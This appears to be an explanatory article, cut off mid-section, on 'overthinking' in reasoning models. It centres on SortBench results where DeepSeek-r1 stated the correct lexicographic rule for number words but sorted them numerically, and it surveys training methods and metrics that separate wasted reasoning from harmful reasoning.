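# Overthinking in reasoning models: how long chains of thought override simple instructions and obvious orderings

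## Reasoning models, simple instructions and two ways to order a list

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This usually improves the answer, especially in mathematics and programming. On some very easy tasks, though, it makes the answer worse. The model writes down the right rule, keeps writing, and then gives an answer that breaks the rule. Researchers call this "overthinking", a word they also use for reasoning that is longer than necessary but does no other harm.

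Suppose someone asks a model to sort the strings "three", "ten", "one" and "two" as Python, a programming language, would. Python sorts lowercase words alphabetically, so the right answer is "one", "ten", "three", "two". The model writes that the items are strings and belong in alphabetical order, but it keeps writing and then returns "one", "two", "three", "ten", which is numerical order. In *SortBench*, a set of sorting tests for language models, Herbold (2025) found this behavior on lists of number words in DeepSeek-r1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

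### Two orders for the same items

Numeric order sorts numbers by value, so 9 comes before 10. Lexicographic order, or dictionary order, ignores value and compares two strings one character at a time, from the left. At the first position where they differ, the string with the earlier character goes first. If the strings match until one ends, the shorter one goes first, so "six" comes before "sixteen".

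As strings, "10" goes before "9" because its first character, "1", comes before "9". The comparison stops there, so the zero doesn't matter. The strings "ten" and "two" both start with "t", so their order depends on the second character, and "ten" goes first because "e" comes before "w".

| Items | Numeric order | Lexicographic order |
|---|---|---|
| Digit strings | "1", "2", "3", "9", "10" | "1", "10", "2", "3", "9" |
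| Number words | "one", "two", "three", "nine", "ten" | "nine", "one", "ten", "three", "two" |

The two orders agree for digit strings of equal length, which is why people who number their files write "09" instead of "9", so that it sorts before "10". Number words can conflict even when they have the same length. The five words in the table form ten pairs, and the two orders conflict in six of them. A reader can therefore usually tell which order produced a sorted list of number words.

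Python's sort order depends on the data type. It sorts the numbers 10 and 9 as 9, 10, but the strings "10" and "9", which differ from the numbers only in their quotation marks, as "10", "9". Herbold relied on this convention and asked the models for "the common sorting of the used data type in Python".

An answer is "obvious" here when the prompt names a short rule that settles the answer by itself, even if a different answer comes to mind first. Without instructions, many people would probably put "three", "ten", "one" and "two" in numeric order, and a model that did the same would be making a reasonable guess about what its user wanted. The mention of Python removes the need to guess, because Python sorts strings by their characters, not by the numbers they name. The model does have to know this, since the prompt never contains the word "lexicographic", but that can't excuse the runs in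 which it wrote out the correct order and then departed from it.

An obvious ordering is not always quick to carry out. A model has very little to keep track of when it orders four words, but it can easily drop an item when it applies the same rule to 256.

### What happens between the question and the answer

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so everything it has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

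A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so how many does he have now? A plain answer is "11". A chain of thought adds the steps before that answer: the 2 cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11.

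Two of their control experiments help explain why the extra text helps. In one, the models replaced the working with as many dots as the equation had characters. In the other, they gave the working after the answer. Both versions did about as well as no working at all, so the gain came from the content of the text and its position before the answer, at least in the 2022 models they tried. Since a good intermediate step can improve the answer that follows, a bad one can presumably make it worse.

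A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. The chain of thought it writes in a single run is called a reasoning trace. In *Don't Overthink It*, a survey of models similar to DeepSeek-R1, Yue, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the model as taking an input *x* and producing a reasoning process *c* = {*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₜ}, where each *c*ᵢ is one step, and then a final answer *y*. In the sorting example, an early *c*ᵢ contains the right rule, but *y* violates it.

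Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. For reasoning models, it depends mostly on the number of tokens in the trace. A reasoning budget is an externally set limit or target for that number. Yue and colleagues describe a method that divides a token allowance between thinking and answering, and stops the thinking when its share runs out so that enough tokens remain for the answer. A simpler method is to state a limit in the prompt. Without such controls, reasoning models often write a full chain of thought even for "What is 2 + 3?"

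### How training makes the traces long

Developers get models to write long traces largely by rewarding right answers. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a single number as its solution or a programming task with a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out one such procedure in detail. They began with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it into an experimental version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question they sampled 16 outputs. Each output earned a reward for a correct final answer and a reward for format, chiefly for putting the reasoning between the designated markers, and the two rewards had equal weight. The algorithm then scored each output against the others in its group:

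*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of output *i*, "std" is the standard deviation, and *A*ᵢ is the output's "advantage". Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 are formatted correctly. The correct outputs then get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the tokens in the correct outputs and less likely to produce those in the wrong ones, with limits on how much one update can change the model.

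Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, with hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model rechecked its work. Guo and colleagues had not taught it to recheck. Longer attempts with more checking evidently succeeded more often on hard problems, so the reward reinforced them.

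The reward has no term for length, and it does not depend on whether the answer follows from what the model wrote earlier. Both omissions matter just as much for the sorting case. A model gets the same reward whether it stops at the right answer or questions that answer five times before returning to it. The freedom to abandon earlier reasoning is useful on difficult mathematics, where a first idea is often wrong. A model should not abandon a rule in a prompt the same way, but this reward penalizes breaking the rule only if that makes the final answer wrong.

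R1-Zero was much better at mathematics than at following instructions. It solved 95.9% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but scored 46.6% on IFEval, which tests whether responses satisfy checkable instructions. It started from a base model without the usual training in following instructions, so its low IFEval score is not evidence that long reasoning hurts instruction following. The released DeepSeek-R1, whose training added stages with broader data and rewards for helpfulness, scored 83.3% on IFEval.

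Output length does not always grow as steadily as in DeepSeek's account. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which outputs first shrank during reinforcement learning and lengthened only after the model had picked up basic skills and begun to link them into plans. It also covers a dispute over whether this training adds any ability. In some experiments, the base model catches up with the reasoning model when given enough attempts per problem, which suggests that the training adds none. Other experiments have found solutions that the base model never produces. Hu and colleagues think these results may be compatible, with reinforcement learning extending what a model can do only when earlier training has supplied the component skills.

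### From a prompting trick to a kind of model

Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that eight worked examples in the prompt made large models write out their steps, which more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On problems that needed only one step, the change was very small or negative. That May another group found that the phrase "think step by step" could have a similar effect. OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes it as a specialized extension of that trick. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, and that its accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time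 spent on each answer. People who compared answers preferred those of an early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o's for mathematics and coding but not for some ordinary language tasks. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, showed its full traces, which is a large part of why so much research on overthinking uses it. Its developers, Guo and colleagues, reported that it still reasoned too much on simpler questions.

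### What models can do in late 2026

Models have since moved well beyond school competitions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, which it credits to an internal frontier model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies many optimization problems are intractable even to approximate slightly better than the standard approximation. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens on average.

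On November 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts how Alpöge found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computing with addition and multiplication. Researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P ≠ NP problem, as Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

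Given these proofs, an inability to put "ten" before "two" is a poor explanation for a current model's mistakes. But Herbold tested different models in early 2025, and success at proving theorems doesn't directly show how often a model breaks a simple rule. A model that can do a task may also fail at it some of the time. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get results on 372. A Lean checker also rejects faulty proofs, whereas a wrongly sorted list usually goes straight to the user.

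For the older models, the errors themselves are better evidence. Herbold ran a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-r1, much smaller than the full model, and it had real trouble with long lists. But a model that could not sort would leave the words in no particular order. In the number-word runs described above, the trace contained the correct rule, but the output ran from the smallest value to the largest, which suggests the model had some skill at sorting but applied it to the wrong property of the words.

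## Sorting number words: what the SortBench experiment found

Herbold published SortBench in April 2025. A programmer can sort a list with one line of code, but for a language model the task combines three known difficulties. The model has to return exactly the items it received, compare them correctly, and sort them by spelling rather than meaning. Sorting by spelling takes no effort with most lists, but number words have a different order by spelling than by meaning.

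Number words were only one of many tasks in SortBench, and most of Herbold's findings concern long lists, lost items and broken formatting. The observation that a model stated one rule and followed another is a small part of the benchmark, and its strength as evidence depends on the prompt, the scoring and the models.

### Lists, prompt and models

The tasks came in three groups. The basic ones used ordinary material such as integers and English words. The advanced ones used negative numbers, decimals within a small range, random strings in mixed upper and lower case, English words with prefixes, and number words. The debug tasks tested for simpler faults with lists that contained duplicates or were already in order. For each task, Herbold generated ten lists at each of eight lengths, doubling from 2 items to 256, so every model received 80 lists of number words. The benchmark did not include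 digit strings such as "10" and "9", so it can't show whether models make the same mistake with those.

The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, told the model to sort the list by the usual Python order for its data type and to return only the sorted list.

Two of the seven models, DeepSeek-r1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, were reasoning models. The other five, which answered without a long chain of thought, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

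### How the scoring works

Herbold gave each output three scores between 0 and 1.

The ValidityScore measures whether the output is a list that Python can read. A proper list scores 1, an almost valid one scores less, one that needs special handling scores even less, and an unreadable one scores 0. Models broke the format in so many ways that Herbold wrote fifteen custom parsers to recover their lists.

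The SortingScore looks at the order of whatever items the output contains. UP is the share of all pairs that are in the wrong order, and UN is the share of neighboring pairs that are:

SortingScore = 1 − (UP + UN) / 2

The FaithfulnessScore compares the items in the output with those in the input. It is 1 if they match exactly, it falls when the model drops items or adds new ones, and it reaches 0 when none of the original items survive. The total then combines all three:

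Total = ValidityScore × (SortingScore + FaithfulnessScore) / 2

Python would sort the list "one", "two", "three", "ten" as "one", "ten", "three", "two". A model that returns the words in numeric order gets three of the six pairs wrong ("two" before "three", "two" before "ten" and "three" before "ten"), so UP is 3/6. Two of the three neighboring pairs are wrong ("two" before "three" and "three" before "ten"), so UN is 2/3. The SortingScore is therefore 1 − (0.50 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.42. The output still contains all four words, so the FaithfulnessScore is 1 and the total is 0.71.

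| Output | UP | UN | SortingScore | FaithfulnessScore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "one", "ten", "three", "two" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "one", "two", "three", "ten" | 3/6 | 2/3 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | at most 0.50 |
| "two", "three", "ten", "one" | 6/6 | 3/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the model turns the words into integers. This is further from the task than ordering the words by value, yet it earns a perfect SortingScore because 1, 2, 3, 10 is in the right order for integers. The error lowers only the FaithfulnessScore, so anyone who looked only at the sorting results would miss it.

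The fourth row is in exact reverse order and still scores 0.50, the lowest possible score for a valid list with all its items. Wrong ordering alone therefore can't explain DeepSeek-r1's average on the longest lists, which was well below 0.50.

The scores also don't distinguish a list that a model sorted by value from one that it simply got wrong, so someone has to read the outputs. A random shuffle has an average SortingScore of 0.50, and numeric order in the example scores slightly lower. For the nine words from "one" to "nine", numeric order scores 0.34, with 25 of 36 pairs and 5 of 8 neighbors in the wrong order.

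### What the seven models scored

The table gives average totals across all tasks, not just number words.

| Model | 2 items | 16 items | 32 items | 128 items | 256 items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.963 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.936 | 0.850 | 0.796 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.859 | 0.716 | 0.82 |
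| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.896 | 0.932 | 0.937 | 0.838 | 0.702 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.846 | 0.528 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.867 | 0.827 | 0.719 | 0.647 | 0.345 | 0.52 |

Of the two reasoning models, o3-mini ranked first overall with a score of 0.977, and DeepSeek-r1 ranked last with 0.524. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.914. These scores are hard to reconcile with any general claim that reasoning harms sorting. Herbold interpreted the results to mean that reasoning improves the abilities tested but brings a risk of overthinking, which o3-mini mostly controlled and DeepSeek-r1 did not.

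The overall score weights each list length by its number of items, so the 256-item lists carry half the weight and the 128-item lists another quarter. If every length counted equally, o3-mini would score 0.993, GPT-4o 0.965 and DeepSeek-r1 0.745. The three would rank in the same order, but the gap between the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-r1, would shrink by almost half. Herbold found no significant differences between any of the models on lists of up to 8 items, and the advantage of o3-mini over GPT-4o became clear only at 256 items.

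The models without long reasoning varied in how well they sorted number words. GPT-4o could not sort them reliably in longer lists, and it had similar trouble with random strings and prefixed English words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted both number words and prefixed words very well, but it lost points because it altered items and often left out the closing bracket, an error the two Claude models each made about 200 times. Llama 3.1 got much worse at 256 items on every task and tended to drop the minus sign from negative numbers.

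GPT-4o's errors show that a model can sort number words incorrectly without first writing a long chain of thought, but it did not necessarily make the same mistake. It was also unreliable with random strings, which have no numeric value to confuse with alphabetical order, so some of its number-word errors may have come from comparing letters incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success is more informative because it shows that a model could infer the right rule from this prompt and apply it without long reasoning.

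### What o3-mini did with the words

o3-mini was the best sorter in the benchmark, and number words were its clearest weakness. It often converted them to integers, the error in the third row of the scoring table.

o3-mini did not do this on short lists. Its average score across all tasks, including number words, was 1.000 with a standard deviation of zero for lists of 2, 4, 8 and 16 items, so it must have sorted all 40 number-word lists at those lengths perfectly. All its conversions in the benchmark came on lists of 32 items or more. The four-word example is convenient for explaining the error, but o3-mini would probably have sorted it correctly.

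Comparing 128 number words letter by letter is laborious, so converting them to integers, which are easier to compare, may have been a shortcut. The longer list may also have created more chances to depart from the sorting rule. The scores fit both explanations.

OpenAI did not expose o3-mini's full traces, so Herbold entered several lists through the ChatGPT website, which shows a summary of the reasoning. In one of two runs with number words, o3-mini treated the words as integers. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the model handled the same kind of list in two different ways, so it did not consistently misunderstand the task.

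For a list of ordinary English words, the summary showed very long reasoning that went through many individual words and letters. The summary also switched from English to German and back, but Herbold couldn't tell whether the reasoning itself did. The answer was the worst obtained through the website.

This evidence doesn't show that o3-mini recognized the right rule and then departed from it. A summary can omit the step where the model identifies the items as strings, or that step may never have happened. o3-mini may simply have misread what the user wanted. Only DeepSeek-r1's traces rule out such a misreading, and only in some runs.

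### Three patterns in DeepSeek-r1's traces

DeepSeek-r1's traces were fully visible. They usually began with a correct description of the task, such as "a list of strings that should be sorted lexicographically". If the reasoning stopped there, the model performed the task as intended. Often the reasoning continued, and Herbold found three ways in which it then went wrong.

Sometimes the model spelled out how sorting works. It compared the letters of the first two strings, then added each of the next strings in turn and compared again. This is a valid way to sort, but it takes a lot of text, and by the end the model was no longer following the instruction to return a sorted Python list. Instead, it explained sorting in general terms, using a few words from the start of the list as examples.

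In other runs, mostly those with numbers, DeepSeek-r1 looked for a relation between the items. Given a list of integers to sort, it would search for an equation that generated them, and its answer then described the supposed pattern. With number words, it made this error in two ways. Sometimes it converted the words to numbers, as o3-mini did. Other times it kept the words but ordered them by value, even in some runs where it had correctly stated at the start that the items were strings and needed lexicographic order.

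In the remaining pattern, the model wrote out the whole list, checked it for mistakes, then wrote it out and checked it again. Each new copy was another chance to lose an item or break the format, and the result got worse with each pass. Herbold did not see this in o3-mini's summaries, which showed it repeating only short parts of a list.

These patterns are different kinds of failure. A model that ends up explaining how sorting works is no longer doing the task. One that repeats the list is still following the task and the rule but damages the data. DeepSeek-r1 kept the task, the list and the format but replaced the rule only in the runs where it stated the lexicographic rule and then sorted by value. The opening example of the previous section shows this behavior, which makes up only part of one of the three patterns.

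The fraction of DeepSeek-r1's 1,760 traces that show these patterns is unknown, because Herbold did not read them all. Herbold found the patterns in a rough reading while investigating outputs that the parsers could not handle. That is a reasonable way to find out why outputs fail, but it favors traces that led to unparseable outputs. A correctly formatted list of number words in numeric order would have passed the parser and attracted less attention, so the reading could understate how often the model sorted by value. It could just as easily overemphasize a few striking cases.

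Sorting by value can explain at most part of DeepSeek-r1's low scores. A complete and valid list gets at least 0.50 in any order, but DeepSeek-r1 averaged 0.345 on lists of 256 items, so many of its outputs must have lost items, broken the format or both. Herbold reached the same conclusion from the separate scores, finding that when DeepSeek-r1 did return a list, it was sorted well, though not as well as those from the large commercial models. On the advanced tasks, however, its SortingScore sometimes rose as the lists got longer, but only because its FaithfulnessScore fell sharply as it returned sorted lists that didn't match the ones requested.

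Herbold's main quantitative evidence for overthinking is that the reasoning traces were longest, on average, when the output was unreadable. This links long reasoning to bad formatting, but it doesn't show whether traces were also longer when models put the number words in numeric order.

### Which DeepSeek model this was

The name of the model Herbold used, "deepseek-r1:70b", is misleading because the full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. The model in SortBench is almost certainly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a distilled version. It is the only version with 70 billion parameters listed in DeepSeek's model card for *DeepSeek-R1*. Ollama, a library of models that people can run on their own machines, also labels it "deepseek-r1:70b" on the page *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16*.

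Distillation here means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on samples that R1 had generated. The distilled model learned to write long traces by imitating R1, not through the reward-based training used for R1. It may have learned to check at length as R1 does without gaining all of R1's ability to use those checks.

The difference looks modest in mathematics, where the model card reports 70.0% for the 70B version and 79.8% for R1 on the 2024 AIME. It may be larger for sorting under an unusual rule. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) tested the full R1 and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version on a word-sorting task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. R1 scored 68.0% and the 32B model only 36.0%, even though the 32B model had scored 72.6% on the AIME, slightly more than the 70B one. They did not test the 70B version, so the comparison is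 indirect, but it is a good reason not to assume that the full R1 would have made Herbold's errors at the same rate.

Herbold also tested the 70B version of Llama 3.1, which is close to a control because it has the same size and family as DeepSeek-r1 but no training in long reasoning. It beat DeepSeek-r1 at every length, scoring 0.985 against 0.867 on two items, 0.925 against 0.719 on 32 and 0.528 against 0.345 on 256. The match is not exact, since DeepSeek-r1 was built on Llama 3.3, but it is much closer than the match between DeepSeek-r1 and GPT-4o. The result suggests that something about the distillation, or about how the distilled model responded to this test, made performance worse.

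The test conditions may have contributed. SortBench put its sorting and formatting rules in the system prompt, but DeepSeek recommends giving R1 models no system prompt and putting all instructions in the user's message, for benchmarks as well as ordinary use. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes the full model as sensitive to prompts and weaker than existing models at producing structured output, which the ValidityScore measures.

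Some of the formatting errors may have nothing to do with overthinking. DeepSeek-r1 often put its list inside the "boxed" command of LaTeX, a typesetting language that mathematicians use. In training, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for mathematical answers in a specified format, such as inside a box, and it advises users to ask for a box for mathematical problems. A model trained this way could easily box a sorted list too, however long it reasoned.

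This objection is weaker for the number-word runs. A model might miss an instruction in the wrong part of the prompt, but in the relevant runs the model wrote down that the strings needed lexicographic order, so the rule did reach its reasoning. The system prompt could still have weakened the rule's influence later in the trace.

### How much the prompt left open

SortBench prompted models to sort data in the "common" order for its type, without stating the rule. A prompt that said "put these words in alphabetical order, ignoring the numbers they name" would have tested more cleanly whether models follow a simple instruction. With Herbold's wording, a model that returns numeric order may have failed to recall how Python sorts strings, inferred that the user cared about the numbers, or recalled the rule but failed to apply it.

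Testing the same lists with prompts that do and don't name alphabetical order would help separate these explanations. If the errors disappeared when the prompt named alphabetical order, the models had mostly been misinterpreting the request; if they persisted, interference from the words' numerical meaning would be the better explanation. Users who want alphabetical order will usually say so, and SortBench doesn't directly measure how often models would get it wrong in that case.

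Herbold's data supports a fairly narrow conclusion. A distilled 70B model from early 2025 sometimes identified the correct order for a list of number words but then sorted them numerically. A stronger reasoning model made a similar error on long lists, but its summaries don't establish why. The data doesn't show how often either model abandoned a rule it had recognized.

### Later sorting tests

Herbold planned to release new SortBench lists every year so that models could not benefit from training on the old ones. No second release appears to have followed, and no one has published a test of how 2026 models sort number words. The closest evidence comes from tests that set a familiar order against an unfamiliar one, or that vary how much a model reasons before it sorts.

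Language models had trouble with unfamiliar sort orders before reasoning models existed. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with an accuracy of 0.80 but into reverse alphabetical order with an accuracy of only 0.32, although the two tasks are equally difficult for a computer program. The researchers estimated that web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often, and they attributed the difference in accuracy to familiarity. When they asked for numbers in ascending or descending order, which web text mentions about equally often, accuracy was similar for both. Long reasoning can't be the source of this bias, although it might give the bias more chances to affect the answer, or the model more chances to correct it.

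The word-sorting task of Kazemi and colleagues puts a similar conflict into the prompt. In half of the task, the model sorts words by an altered alphabet, for example one in which "r" and "p" have swapped places, so that "rain" comes before "pain". The other half asks the model to find mistakes in someone else's sorting steps. Some models understood the new alphabet but still sorted by the English one, which closely resembles what DeepSeek-r1 did with number words. Here the prompt states the sorting rule, so an unspecified order can't explain the error.

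Yet reasoning models did far better on this task than the others. o3-mini at high reasoning effort scored 77.5% and the full R1 68.0%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 26.0% and GPT-4o 22.0%. These figures combine both halves of the task, so they don't show how often models fell back on the English alphabet. They do suggest that long reasoning helps a model follow an unfamiliar order more often than it interferes.

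Kazemi and colleagues give a related example in which o3-mini fell back on a familiar order. The prompt presented sentences from an invented variant of English with its own adjective order, and the model had to work out that order and pick the sentences that obeyed it. o3-mini correctly inferred two partial sequences, one running from size to origin and the other from material to age, but the examples did not show how the two fitted together. o3-mini assumed that material comes after origin, as it does in standard English, and chose six sentences when only one was correct. Because the examples left this point open, the error is milder than contradicting a rule the model had already stated.

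More reasoning also helped in a test of chronological order. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort ordered events without a mistake at every list length, and also when it had to select a subset of the events first. With low or minimal effort, it got worse as the lists grew, much like earlier models. Because this test compares different amounts of reasoning within one model, it is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than SortBench's comparison of seven different models. But the requested order was also the natural order, so the test couldn't show whether more reasoning makes a model switch from one to the other.

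Yang, Wang and colleagues also used sorting to test teams of models in *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*. They gave each AI agent one part of a list and required the group to produce a single order by exchanging messages. Success fell sharply as the number of agents grew because the agents failed to coordinate, for example by disagreeing over conventions and when to stop. These results therefore have little bearing on whether a single model follows a rule.

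The most recent test is *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), which covers five models, including GPT-5.4, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, on six kinds of letter puzzle that use a scrambled alphabet. One of the six involves sorting. On the puzzles with the simplest spacing between letters, GPT-5.4 reached 89.33% accuracy at low reasoning effort and took 9.1 seconds per problem. Only Kimi-K3 did better. GLM-5.3 was the slowest, at 63.8 seconds, and the least accurate, at 58.67%.

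This may be overthinking in a current model, but GLM-5.3 may also have taken longer because it found the puzzles harder, and response time depends on the hardware and on how fast a model produces text. The percentages average over all six puzzle types, and one type, repairing a faulty alphabetical sequence, caused more of the errors than most. The results show that some 2026 models still have considerable trouble with an unfamiliar alphabet, but they don't measure how often those models would write down the right order for "three", "ten", "one" and "two" and then return the wrong one.

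## What counts as overthinking: wasted reasoning and harmful reasoning

We can't tell from a long response time, like GLM-5.3's, whether a model had the right answer and then lost it, as DeepSeek-r1 seems to have done in its sorting errors. Researchers first studied the milder kind of overthinking, in which the extra reasoning changes nothing. Yue and colleagues' definition covers both kinds, along with slow responses and higher costs. The two kinds need separate measures because a model can waste thousands of tokens on a question and still answer it correctly.

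### Overthinking as waste

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional ones (1,953% more) to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 13 solutions. The first took 39 tokens and was correct. The model then counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. It used 901 tokens in total.

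To measure this, Chen and colleagues defined "outcome efficiency" as the share of a response that the model needed to reach its first correct answer, averaged over *N* problems:

ξ = (1/*N*) Σ σᵢ × (*F*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ)

*T*ᵢ is the number of tokens in response *i*, and *F*ᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer. σᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The response to 2 plus 3 scores 39/901, or 4.3%. On three sets of mathematics problems, QwQ-32B-Preview and the full DeepSeek-R1 scored between 42% and 52%. In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. R1 also repeated itself more on easy problems, averaging 4.6 solutions on the easier levels of one set and 3.9 on the harder ones.

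This formula can't detect when a model finds the correct answer and then abandons it. Because σᵢ depends only on whether a correct answer appears somewhere in the response, a response that reaches the correct answer, 5, but ends with 6 can score as well as one that ends with 5.

Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, count the wasted tokens directly, with two scores:

Global score = average over questions of (the model's mean length − the shortest correct response from any model)

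Local score = average over questions of (the model's longest response − its shortest)

QwQ-32B had a global score of 11,248 tokens and a local score of 13,662, while gemma-2-9b-it, which is not a reasoning model, had scores of 161 and 131. But QwQ-32B was also the most accurate of the five reasoning models, at 94%, so a model can waste many tokens and still make few errors. Oddly, a model that wrote exactly 5,000 tokens every time would have a local score of zero.

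A third measure combines length with accuracy. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, including addition, finding a median and sorting integers. They converted each model's average length *T* to an efficiency *E* between 0 and 1, using the shortest and longest averages in the study, and then took the harmonic mean of *E* and the accuracy *A*:

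*E* = 1 − (*T* − *T*min) / (*T*max − *T*min)

Overthinking Score = 2*AE* / (*A* + *E*)

Despite the name, a higher score is better. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 78.9% of the answers right with an average of 379 tokens and scored 0.863. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, got 72.2% right with 6,066 tokens and scored 0.352. The lower accuracy could mean the longer reasoning did harm, but the two models had different training, and the comparison doesn't show that Phi-4-reasoning ever reached the right answers to the questions it missed. A more accurate model can also score lower. Qwen3-14B got 86.5% right but scored below Phi-4, at 0.727, because it averaged 3,608 tokens.

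Length alone is a poor guide to wasted reasoning. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey et al., 2025) compares Qwen3-235B-A22B with its thinking mode on and off. On first-grade word problems, thinking made responses about seven times as long and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 100%. On the paper's hardest date calculations, it made them about ten times as long and raised accuracy from 8.7% to 45.4%. Zhang and colleagues therefore define overthinking as continuing to reason after the gain from further reasoning has dropped below a chosen threshold. They also describe a common pattern, the "Explorer", in which a model may find the correct answer early and keep trying alternatives. Whether it then returns to the correct answer matters far more to the user than how many tokens it used.

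### Finding the right answer and losing it

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) check what a model would have answered at each point in its reasoning. They let the model write a full trace, split it into steps at the line breaks, and cut it before the first step and after every step, so a trace with *N* steps gives *N* + 1 prefixes. To each prefix they add a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly got the answer, followed by the start of an answer box. This forces the model to give an answer, which they compare with the known one.

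If some prefix gives the correct answer and the full trace does too, any reasoning after the first correct prefix is verbose overthinking. If some prefix gives the correct answer but the full trace ends in a wrong one, the run is a case of harmful overthinking. For a set *D* of problems, the rate of harmful overthinking is

*H* = (1/|*D*|) Σ *h*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the run on problem *x* was harmful and 0 otherwise. All the problems count in the denominator |*D*|, including those the model never solved.

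Here is how the method would treat an invented trace for the four number words:

| Prefix | Step just added | Forced answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "one", "two", "three", "ten" | No |
| 1 | The items are strings, so Python sorts them alphabetically. | "one", "ten", "three", "two" | Yes |
| 2 | "One" goes first, then "ten", "three" and "two". | "one", "ten", "three", "two" | Yes |
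| 3 | Wait, these words stand for 3, 10, 1 and 2. | "one", "two", "three", "ten" | No |
| 4 | In order, that is 1, 2, 3 and 10. | "one", "two", "three", "ten" | No |

The first correct prefix is prefix 1 and the final answer is wrong, so *h* is 1. If the model had stopped after step 2, *h* would be 0, and step 2 would be verbose overthinking because the answer was available without it. If this were the only harmful run among ten, *H* would be 0.1.

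DeepSeek-r1's number-word errors probably fit this definition, since the model did the task correctly in runs where its reasoning stopped early. But no one has cut the failed traces short to test whether the model could have given the right list at an earlier point. It might not have, even where the trace states the rule correctly, because a model can still apply a correct rule badly.

### How often it happened

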